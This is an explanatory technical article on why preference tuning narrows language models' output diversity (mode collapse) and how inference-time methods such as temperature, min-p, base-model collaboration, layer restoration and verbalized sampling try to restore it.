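# Recovering a Spread of Outputs from Preference-Tuned Language Models at Inference Time

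## What preference tuning does to a model's spread of outputs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers turn one into a chat assistant in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which continues a passage with text that resembles its training data. *Post-training* is all the training that follows, and it teaches the base model to follow instructions. *Preference tuning* is the part of post-training that pushes the model toward responses that people, or another model standing in for them, rate higher.

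Preference-tuned models are far more useful than base models, but many give nearly the same answer every time, even when dozens of answers would do. Researchers call this *mode collapse* (the mode of a distribution is its most probable value). *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tuned model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same pun about a fork in the road each time. This is a nuisance for brainstorming and a bigger problem for anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents or treats disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. Several methods are meant to restore the spread at inference time, when the model is answering requests and its weights are fixed.

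### From a prompt to a sampled answer

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network turns the tokens into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi$, and a matrix $W$ turns that vector into one score (a *logit*) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes these probabilities as $\text{softmax}(W\phi)$. A sampler draws one token from them and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce different responses, and their frequencies over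 many calls are the *sampled distribution*.

Post-training changes the weights behind those scores. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example prompts with written answers and raises the probability of each token in the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons in which a rater picked one of two responses. Developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to these choices, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response, and then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

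$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs, aiming for the same ideal solution. Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program verifies a mathematical answer or runs code and gives a reward of 1 for a pass.

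Four quantities describe what happens to the spread. Take a fair coin and a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

- *Entropy*, $-\sum p\log p$, measures how spread out one distribution is. The fair coin has 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the biased coin 0.33.
- *Total variation distance* (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Between the two coins it is 0.4.
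- *KL divergence*, $\sum p\log(p/q)$, measures how far $p$ departs from $q$, and the order matters. From biased to fair it is 0.37 nats, and from fair to biased 0.51.
- *Calibration* is agreement between probabilities and outcomes. If a model attaches 70% to each of 100 answers and 70 turn out right, it is calibrated on them; if 50 do, it is overconfident.

Entropy, total variation distance and KL divergence can be computed from probabilities alone, but measuring calibration also requires facts about the world. A model can therefore have high entropy and still be badly calibrated.

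### How large the narrowing is

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted every response to an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together, and averaged the similarity within each set of 50. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the sets, whereas responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82.

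The comparison with unrelated prompts overstates this effect. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller. There is also no human baseline. A river appears in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time in Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, alongside a range of rarer images, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

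Neither study compares base models with their tuned versions, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) makes that comparison. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted the questions where all ten answers meant the same thing. The share was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. But some tuning recipes produce very little collapse. The share was 5.5% for tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B, 1.0% for tuned Mistral-7B, and 0.5% for a model from the open Tülu 3 series.

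### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues put the cause in the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters should favour the more conventional of two equally good responses, and a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will learn this taste along with everything else. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a stand-in for how typical a response is, and write the reward as

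$$r(y) = Q(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

for a given prompt, where $Q$ is real quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt.

The RLHF objective has a known exact solution, in which the tuned probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Put the biased reward in, and the typicality term becomes $\exp(\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}/\beta)$, which is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The noise is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is

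$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{Q(y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}$$

with the exponent $\gamma = 1+\alpha/\beta$, which is above 1 whenever the bias is positive.

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The quality term is the same for all three, so it cancels. With $\gamma = 4$, the fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.45, and the TV between the two distributions is 0.37. The bias raises the first joke's probability only because that joke was already the most common in the base model.

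Zhang and colleagues tested for a positive $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. One standard deviation of extra typicality raised the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical control for correctness, the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.46 and 0.49.

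This is decent evidence that raters reward typical text at equal correctness, but weaker evidence for the formula. Correctness is only part of quality, and a clearly organised answer may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, in which case some of the estimated $\alpha$ belongs in $Q$. The regression also uses the average log-probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the *whole response*. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a per-token coefficient of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.003 on the whole response. With $\beta = 0.1$ that makes $\gamma$ about 1.03, which is hardly any sharpening; with $\beta = 0.001$ it makes $\gamma$ about 3.9, close to the worked example. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula therefore wouldn't predict how much collapse to expect. The test also didn't include training a model on data with the bias removed, which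 would directly show how much of the narrowing the bias causes.

Zhang and colleagues found that in four more preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These checks do not control for correctness. GPT-4 did the rating in one of the datasets, so the bias may not be specifically human. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges favoured text that they could easily predict. It also reports that post-training barely increases a model's preference for predictable text, even though it makes the model's own writing more predictable.

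### Collapse without biased raters

The same exact solution can narrow a distribution with $\alpha$ at zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses under it:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better-scored response over its rival by more than $10^{43}$. In the three-joke example with $\beta = 0.05$, if the reward model mistakenly scores the first joke 0.1 above the others, the probabilities become about 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. This is almost the same collapse as before, but without any typicality bias. If the third joke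 gets the extra 0.1 instead, its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.65. We can tell the two accounts apart because typicality bias always sharpens the distribution toward what the base model already favoured, while reward errors can concentrate it on any response.

Checkable tasks are different because every correct answer earns the same reward. With no reward gap between them, correct answers keep their ratios from the reference model, so a rare correct solution stays rare relative to the others however weak the penalty is. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want all good answers to have high probability, but it would be the desired result for someone trying to recover the base model's proportions.

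The penalty is supposed to prevent all this, and in a narrow sense it does. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that maximising reward with no penalty turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every response the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability, though that probability could be as small as one in $10^{43}$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward itself, which the penalty merely opposes and only holds off if someone tunes it well.

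GX-Chen and colleagues show that when a model is flexible enough to represent several peaks, the size of $\beta$ and the gaps in reward determine whether the solution has one peak or several. This holds for either direction of the KL divergence. A popular explanation instead attributes the loss of spread to RLHF's penalty on the "reverse" KL, from the tuned model to the reference. Textbooks describe fitting by reverse KL as mode-seeking because a model too simple to cover two peaks settles on one, but this intuition doesn't carry over to a model that can represent both.

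These results describe the end point of perfect training, while Tomihari looks at the steps on the way. In the two models measured, feature vectors for unrelated texts point in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.61 and 0.66). An update that rewards a token in one context therefore tends to make the same token more likely in other contexts. Since the rewarded tokens are ones the model itself just sampled, training mostly reinforces what was already likely.

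### Which stage takes the diversity

A good deal of the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning or DPO begins, and none of this explains that part. SFT teaches a model to reproduce its training answers, including how varied they are. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured the entropy of features such as location, genre and the main character's name. Variety increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among tuned models. The released tuned models had been through more than SFT, so that comparison doesn't isolate SFT's effect, but in the team's own fine-tuning runs, training on more SFT examples also reduced variety. The data can also give a model specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes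 how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

SFT pulls a model's spread of outputs toward that of its training data, so it can widen the spread as well as narrow it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers match and compared this with the rate in human data. On three large social surveys, three of the four tuned starting models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough fine-tuning on the survey answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began more varied than the human solutions, and fine-tuning reduced their variety toward the human level. Most assistants, however, are fine-tuned on data that are narrower than the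 web.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how diversity changes at each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the checkpoint from every stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt from 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks. The Think models were trained on the written-out reasoning of two teacher models, and the Instruct models on a wider mix of sources. The RL-Zero models were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change in semantic diversity (the average distance between embeddings) at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

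| Olmo 3 lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full lineages, SFT reduced the spread most, before the model had seen any preference pairs, so typicality bias in preference data cannot be the main cause there, at least not directly. It could still account for part of the 23 points that Instruct lost during DPO, though GPT models rather than people judged some of the pairs. The comparison isn't quite clean, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT and so had to recover from a deeper collapse. In the stages that Liu measured, DPO caused the larger drop, with entropy per token falling from 1.175 nats to 1.055 at SFT and then to 0.776 at DPO. But Liu's figures measure entropy per token rather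 than distance in meaning, and the training recipes also differed. These results suggest that the stage where most of the loss occurs depends on the recipe, and that Zhang and colleagues found one contributor but overstated its role by calling it fundamental.

Some of the diversity that RL-Zero models keep consists of mistakes. They got 50% to 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K right on the first attempt, against 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues separated mistakes from valid variation by measuring diversity again among correct outputs only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the coding tests, where almost all the lost diversity was error. A method that restored all of the base model's spread would therefore restore its errors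 too.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that inference-time fixes alone cannot address the collapse. Their evidence is that the Think models' outputs stayed just as narrow when the models were forced to answer without writing out their reasoning, but this rules out only one intervention. Schaeffer and colleagues raised measured diversity across 15 models by rewording the prompt, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

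### Three things a recovered spread might match

If a method makes a tuned model's answers vary again, whether they vary correctly depends on which distribution they should match. Three candidates are easy to confuse, and they can differ even for a simple question such as whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. A base model's distribution reflects how often the answer is yes in text like its training data. If the model is simulating survey respondents, the right distribution matches the share of people who would say yes, which might be quite different. A well-founded belief about the fact itself puts nearly all the probability on no.

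In the typicality account, preference tuning loses the base model's distribution. That distribution is the natural target for someone who wants to recover the variety of human writing, but it isn't guaranteed to be fair or true. A stated or human target has to come from outside the model: a survey result, an instruction to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, or the even spread over good answers that GX-Chen and colleagues want. Diversity scores are a poor check on whether a model matches such a target, because its answers can be exactly as varied as the public's while favoring the opposite opinions. For example, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time have the same entropy and the same chance that two flips agree, but the total variation (TV) distance between them is 0.8.

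When a model's spread of outputs is meant to represent its belief about what is true, it should be judged by calibration instead. On TruthfulQA, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from 16 samples gave lower accuracy than taking a single answer for every model they tested, including the base model. The most common answer was often the misconception the question was written to test for. Restoring the base model's spread would not have made those frequencies reliable degrees of belief.

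The user's intent needs its own probability estimate, separate from the base model's frequencies. Someone who asks for the time in Portland may mean Oregon or Maine. The right probability for each depends on who is asking and from where, while the base model's frequencies mostly reflect how often each city appears in text.

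## Changing the decoding step

Once the network has scored the vocabulary, the sampler still has to pick a token, and this is the easiest part of the system to change. The usual control is *temperature*. The sampler divides every logit $z_v$ by a number $T$ before applying the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} \propto p(v)^{1/T}$$

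A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one sharpens it, and a higher one flattens it. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=1$, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T=2$.

If the typicality account were complete, preference tuning would only raise the base distribution to a power $\gamma$, and sampling whole responses at temperature $\gamma$ would undo it, because $(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. For example, the three jokes whose probabilities went from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 with $\gamma = 4$ would return to their original probabilities at $T=4$.

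### Why a hotter model is not the base model

Ordinary samplers apply temperature to one token at a time, which has a different effect from applying it to whole responses. Suppose a base model opens a joke with "Why" 40% of the time and always continues to the same pun. The other 60% of the time it opens with "A" and continues to one of six jokes, each with an overall probability of 10%. Tuning with $\gamma = 2$ squares these seven probabilities, and after rescaling, the pun's probability is 73%. A whole-response temperature of 2 takes square roots of the tuned probabilities and, after rescaling, returns the pun to 40%. A token-by-token sampler at the same temperature takes square roots of the opening probabilities, 73% for "Why" and 27% for "A", and only lowers the pun to 62%, because it doesn't account for the 27% being split among six jokes.

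Karan and Du (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two procedures differ. They wanted to sharpen distributions, but the same algebra applies to flattening them. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof: the token-level version rescales at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far, while the whole-response version rescales once. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two agree on the final token, so the correction would be exact for one-token answers such as yes or no. For longer answers, according to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), a sampler would need information about what can follow each candidate token, which ordinary decoding doesn't compute.

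Tuning also changed the distribution for reasons other than typicality. Raising the full solution $\pi^*$ to the power $1/\gamma$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)^{1/\gamma} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{Q(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

because $\beta\gamma = \alpha+\beta$. So even perfect whole-response sampling would return the base distribution tilted toward quality. Many users would prefer that tilt, but any errors in the reward model come along with it. Temperature never changes a ranking. If a reward error has lifted the rarest joke from 0.2 to 0.65, that joke stays on top at every temperature.

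Some probability gaps are also too wide to even out by raising the temperature, because irrelevant tokens become too likely. If a model gives one answer a million times the probability of another, a 70/30 split between them requires a temperature of about 16. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens each have a billionth of the top answer's probability, or about 0.01% in total. At that temperature, each of them has 28% of the top answer's weight, and the two real answers together come up about once in 20,000 draws.

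### Cutting off the tail

Truncation samplers delete unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest. *Top-k* keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. *Top-p* works down the ranking and stops at the smallest set $S$ for which

$$\sum_{v\in S} p(v) \ge p$$

with $p$ often 0.9 or 0.95. *Min-p*, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token for which

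$$p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot \max_u p(u)$$

with $p_{\text{base}}$ usually between 0.05 and 0.1. Their example is a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the dispersion of something. At $T=1$ the model gives "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At $T=3$ "light" drops to 34.4%, and top-p still lets in "water" and "moisture". Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%.

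Truncation by itself can only narrow a distribution, but it might help diversity by making a high temperature usable. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity, and that human raters preferred it. Reviewers for ICLR 2025 scored the paper among the best submissions.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker evidence for min-p. The original analysis had left out a third of the human scores, those for plain temperature sampling. They included these scores and compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Of the 12 comparisons, 5 favoured min-p at the usual significance threshold, but only 1 remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. They also tested the samplers at a range of temperatures on GSM8K, where min-p did about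 as well as the others when each sampler had the same number of settings to try. They allow that min-p may help a little at high temperatures, where every sampler does worse. Nguyen and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. At $T=1.5$ Mistral 7B scored 18.4% on GSM8K with min-p and 0.7% with top-p, but at $T=0.7$ it scored about 35% with both.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains the pattern with a newer controlled test. It ran 13 open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they rambled until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Truncation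 recovered most of this loss, and the best sampler for each model and task came within six points of the accuracy at 0.7. For six of the more stable models, no truncation sampler clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, which is roughly where developers set their defaults. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per test, the data can't rule out gains of up to 9.

Post-training affects how much accuracy a model loses at higher temperatures. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points and Llama lost 38. La Rosa measured only accuracy, so these results don't show whether the rescued outputs were more varied.

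### Calibration as the bottleneck

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied diversity directly in 14 models and concluded that no rule based on keeping the top-ranked tokens can recover much of it. They trace the problem to what they call calibration, which they note isn't directly related to whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Their framework starts from the set $V$ of valid responses to a request. *Validity* is the total probability the model gives to that set. *Diversity* is $e^{H}/|V|$, where $H$ is the entropy among valid responses, so diversity equals 1 when all valid responses are equally likely. For the three equally good jokes, diversity is 0.93 under the base model and 0.53 after tuning. A model has good *order calibration* if every valid next token ranks above every invalid one. It has good *shape calibration* if each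 token's probability is proportional to the number of valid responses it can lead to.

One experiment tested whether the model ranks valid next tokens above invalid ones. Each candidate token was added separately to a partly written answer to an open-ended request. The model then completed the text by always choosing its top-ranked token, and a second model, which agreed with human labels 81% of the time, graded the result. In a short story beginning "In", the top-ranked continuation led to a good story set in 2045. The token at rank 208 produced the typo "Ineeded", while the one at rank 35,007 led to a good story about Darth Vader's castle. Valid and invalid tokens are mixed far down the list, so a strict cutoff discards good alternatives and a loose one lets in invalid tokens.

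They repeated this for three tokens in a row, testing 100 candidates at each step, and the best achievable compromise got worse with each token. Larger models did only slightly better. The losses also multiply. If each of 20 choices keeps 90% of the valid continuations, only 12% of the valid responses remain reachable.

To estimate how much diversity is lost to bad token ordering, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built an "oracle". For the first two steps it drew only from tokens already graded valid, and then the model continued normally. They compared it with each ordinary sampler at the most diverse setting that kept validity at 0.8 or more. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40 for the oracle, 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and plain temperature sampling. The oracle's lead over top-k is small next to the reported spread of about 0.15. The oracle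 also drew its valid tokens with equal probability, so some of its lead may come from that equal weighting rather than from a better set of tokens.

The researchers tested the shape of the model's probability distribution on requests with a known list of valid answers, such as naming a random US state or writing a few random digits, so they could calculate validity and diversity exactly. Raising the temperature made rare valid answers more likely, but it added even more probability to invalid ones. This trade-off between diversity and validity was worse for four digits than for two. They also proved a limit for an idealised model that ranks every valid token above every invalid one and whose probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. As the required validity approaches 100%, the maximum diversity halves with every position that offers a real choice, so ten such positions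 leave at most about a thousandth of full diversity.

The US state test is less discouraging than the paper's general conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the valid tokens first, and a sampler given only the number of tokens to keep reached perfect validity and diversity. Top-k, top-p and min-p failed on this task because they didn't find the right cutoff. Anyone who can list the acceptable answers in advance can avoid this problem. On digits that had to satisfy a condition on their sum, even the correct number of tokens wasn't enough, because valid and invalid tokens were mixed in the ranking.

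I would call this good evidence that decoding rules struggle, and weaker evidence about how badly.

The ranking test counts every kept token equally, whereas a real sampler gives an invalid token at rank 900 very little probability. Under the study's definition of diversity, all valid answers should also be equally probable. This target comes from outside the model and would be wrong for simulating a survey. The study does not establish whether pretraining or post-training causes the miscalibration.

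### Borrowing tokens from the base model

If the tuned model's own probabilities are the problem, the decoder could draw on the base model's instead. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B by drawing ten responses per prompt from each and counting the groups with different meanings. The base responses were more varied, averaging 8.13 groups to the tuned version's 2.58, but a reward model scored them lower, at 1.28 compared with 7.62.

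Their method, BACo, has the two models write a single response together:

1. The tuned model writes the first token.
2. At the end of each word, a rule called the router decides which model writes next. In the best-performing version, the tuned model takes over if the next token is punctuation or formatting.
3. Otherwise the router checks the base model's most probable token. If its probability is below a chosen threshold, the base model writes. If not, the tuned model does.
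4. The response can end only when the end marker is the tuned model's top choice.

The idea is that several continuations are plausible where the base model is unsure. Raising the threshold has the base model generate more of the text, and in practice it contributes most near the beginning.

Wang and colleagues compared methods by varying each one's settings and measuring the area under its curve of diversity against quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over three kinds of task, BACo scored 0.40, the best competing method 0.26, and the tuned model at various temperatures 0.19. On one benchmark, however, a router that chose between the models at random scored 0.45, against 0.47 for the best rule. Pairing two tuned models scored only 0.01. The random router did worse than the best rule on measures of meaning, so the rule does help, but most of the gain in area comes from including a base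 model.

The loss in quality depends on the threshold. With Llama-3.1-70B and the threshold set to match min-p's average reward, 15% of BACo's outputs were clearly varied (similarity below 0.6), compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. Most of BACo's outputs were therefore still similar. Four expert raters preferred BACo to the tuned model on diversity for 79% of prompts on one benchmark and 64% on another, and also rated its quality higher. However, both sets of outputs had reward scores of about 5.9, well below the tuned model's 7.62 at default settings in the first test, so the raters may not have seen the tuned model at its best.

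BACo needs up to twice the computation per token. The prototype took 22.9 seconds per response, compared with 9.8 seconds for the tuned model alone, and used about twice the memory. Setting the threshold to favor diversity also made some responses stop too early.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, average the base and tuned models' probabilities instead of switching between the models. They truncate the tuned model's distribution first, so the base model can change the probabilities of the remaining tokens but can't restore those removed. This raised diversity in every model they tested except Llama 3.1 8B.

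### Putting pretrained layers back

The base and tuned versions of a language model have the same stack of layers but different weights. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replace one continuous block of the tuned model's layers with the corresponding layers from the base model. The result is a single hybrid model that takes no more compute to run than the tuned one.

To choose the block of layers, they prompt the model for random characters, such as an integer from 0 to 5 and nothing else. The probability on valid characters measures quality, and the entropy among them measures diversity. They try every possible block and pick the most diverse one that keeps at least 90% of the tuned model's quality score. The search takes 30 to 60 minutes on one GPU. It selected layers 12 to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 to 27 in Qwen2.5-7B and 17 to 27 in Gemma-2-9B.

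Zhang, Wang and Soh report substantial gains in diversity with high quality on creative writing, open-ended questions and mathematics. Surprisingly, settings chosen using a test with one-character answers are also useful for stories. They explain this by saying that mode collapse occurs in particular layers, which is plausible for Llama but less so for Qwen, where the method replaces 16 of the 28 layers.

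### Spacing out the draws

Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, keeps the model's probabilities unchanged but makes the draws depend on one another. Each possible response corresponds to an arc on a circle, with a length equal to its probability. Ordinary sampling picks points on the circle independently, so several can land in the same arc. An existing method, arithmetic sampling, picks one random starting point and spaces the others evenly around the circle. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere, so each response taken alone has the same distribution as before, but the batch is more varied.

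Sato's addition, DAST, reorders the vocabulary so that tokens with similar meanings are next to each other. This makes evenly spaced points less likely to land on both "Christmas" and "christmas", as they might in the usual order. The reordering takes a few minutes per model, and the sampler adds about two microseconds per token.

The claim of no trade-off is correct in this sense, but the benefit is small. Sato tested four small models on ProtoQA, a benchmark of questions with many acceptable answers, scored by how many common human answers a batch covers. With three answers per question, evenly spaced draws improved coverage by 2 to 4 percentage points over independent ones, and the new vocabulary order added at most 0.33 points. The method can't do much about a severe collapse. If one joke has a probability of 0.87, three draws include a different joke 34% of the time when they are independent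 and 39% of the time when they are evenly spaced.

### Access and the distribution each method returns

None of these methods exactly recovers the base model's distribution, and none takes a survey result or a stated split as its target. They differ in how much of the system a user has to control.

| Method | Access needed | What each response is drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, min-p | A sampling setting, or token probabilities | A flattened or trimmed version of the tuned model's distribution |
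| BACo | Both models, with control over each token; the best rule also needs the base model's probabilities | A mixture that leans on the base model where it is unsure |
| Averaging base and tuned probabilities | Token probabilities from both models | A mixture restricted to tokens the tuned model keeps |
| Layer restoration | The weights of both models | The hybrid model's own distribution |
| DAST | Token probabilities, control of the random draw and the model's token embeddings | Exactly the tuned model's distribution |

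Three of the five methods require a base model, which developers of closed assistants generally don't release. Some services let users set the temperature or top-p, but someone with only a chat window can't use any of these methods and has to change the prompt instead.

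## Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, which asks the model for several candidate answers and a probability for each, so that the user can pick among them at random. Zhang and colleagues proposed it together with their typicality account of mode collapse. It doesn't require access to weights, token probabilities or sampling settings, which helps because some services have stopped exposing those settings. For example, *Gacha Decoding* (2026) leaves out high-temperature tests on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 because neither service lets users change the temperature while the model's reasoning mode is on.

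Verbalized sampling clearly gives more varied answers than repeating the same question, but so does asking for a plain list. It is much less clear how much variety the probabilities add.

### From the prompt to a chosen answer

The standard version has four steps.

1. The prompt asks for $k$ responses to the request, often five, each with a probability between 0 and 1. It defines this number as the estimated probability of the response "relative to the full distribution".
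2. The model writes all $k$ candidates in one reply, using tags or the data format JSON.
3. A program extracts each text and its number, which is a *verbalized probability*.
4. The program picks one candidate. A weighted draw follows the verbalized probabilities, and a uniform draw ignores them. Anyone who wants a whole collection keeps all the candidates.

Suppose a model writes five coffee jokes and assigns them probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. These add up to 0.95, so a weighted draw divides each by 0.95 and picks the first joke 42% of the time. A uniform draw picks it 20% of the time. Both methods require generating five jokes to get one.

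The program repeats the call to collect more answers. Zhang and colleagues used five candidates per call for creative writing and 20 for short factual questions. When they varied the number of candidates per call, $k$, from 1 to 20 on poems, larger values gave more diversity and somewhat lower quality.

Verbalized sampling also has two variants. In the chain-of-thought variant, the model writes out its reasoning before it lists the candidates. In the multi-turn variant, the user asks for five candidates and then for more in the same conversation, so the earlier candidates are in the model's context. Here the user asks for a "confidence", meaning how typical the response is, instead of a probability.

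The prompt can also adjust diversity by asking only for responses whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.10. On jokes, poems and stories, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally gave more varied responses as the threshold fell from 1 to 0.001. On short factual questions, GPT-4.1 found the largest share of valid answers at a threshold of about 0.1, and the share of its responses that were correct tended to fall as the threshold dropped. Below 0.01, the models often returned nothing.

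Nothing enforces the threshold, because the same model chooses the responses and writes their probabilities. For long texts, the numbers can't be the actual probabilities. If each token of a 200-token poem had a probability of one half, the whole poem would have a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$, so every poem would fall below any threshold a user is likely to set. In creative writing, the instruction probably works as a request for less typical answers.

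### One joke, a list or a distribution

Zhang and colleagues explain the method with the extreme case of a tuned model that always gives the most probable reply to any prompt. They argue that the user can still recover some diversity by asking for several answers in one reply.

The base model gives the three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A fully collapsed model asked for one joke always tells the first, so its total variation distance (TV) from the base distribution is 0.5. If the user asks for a list of three, the most probable reply is a list without weights. The natural choice is to sample from it uniformly, which gives each joke a probability of one third and lowers the TV to 0.17. If the user asks for jokes with their probabilities, the most probable reply also includes weights.

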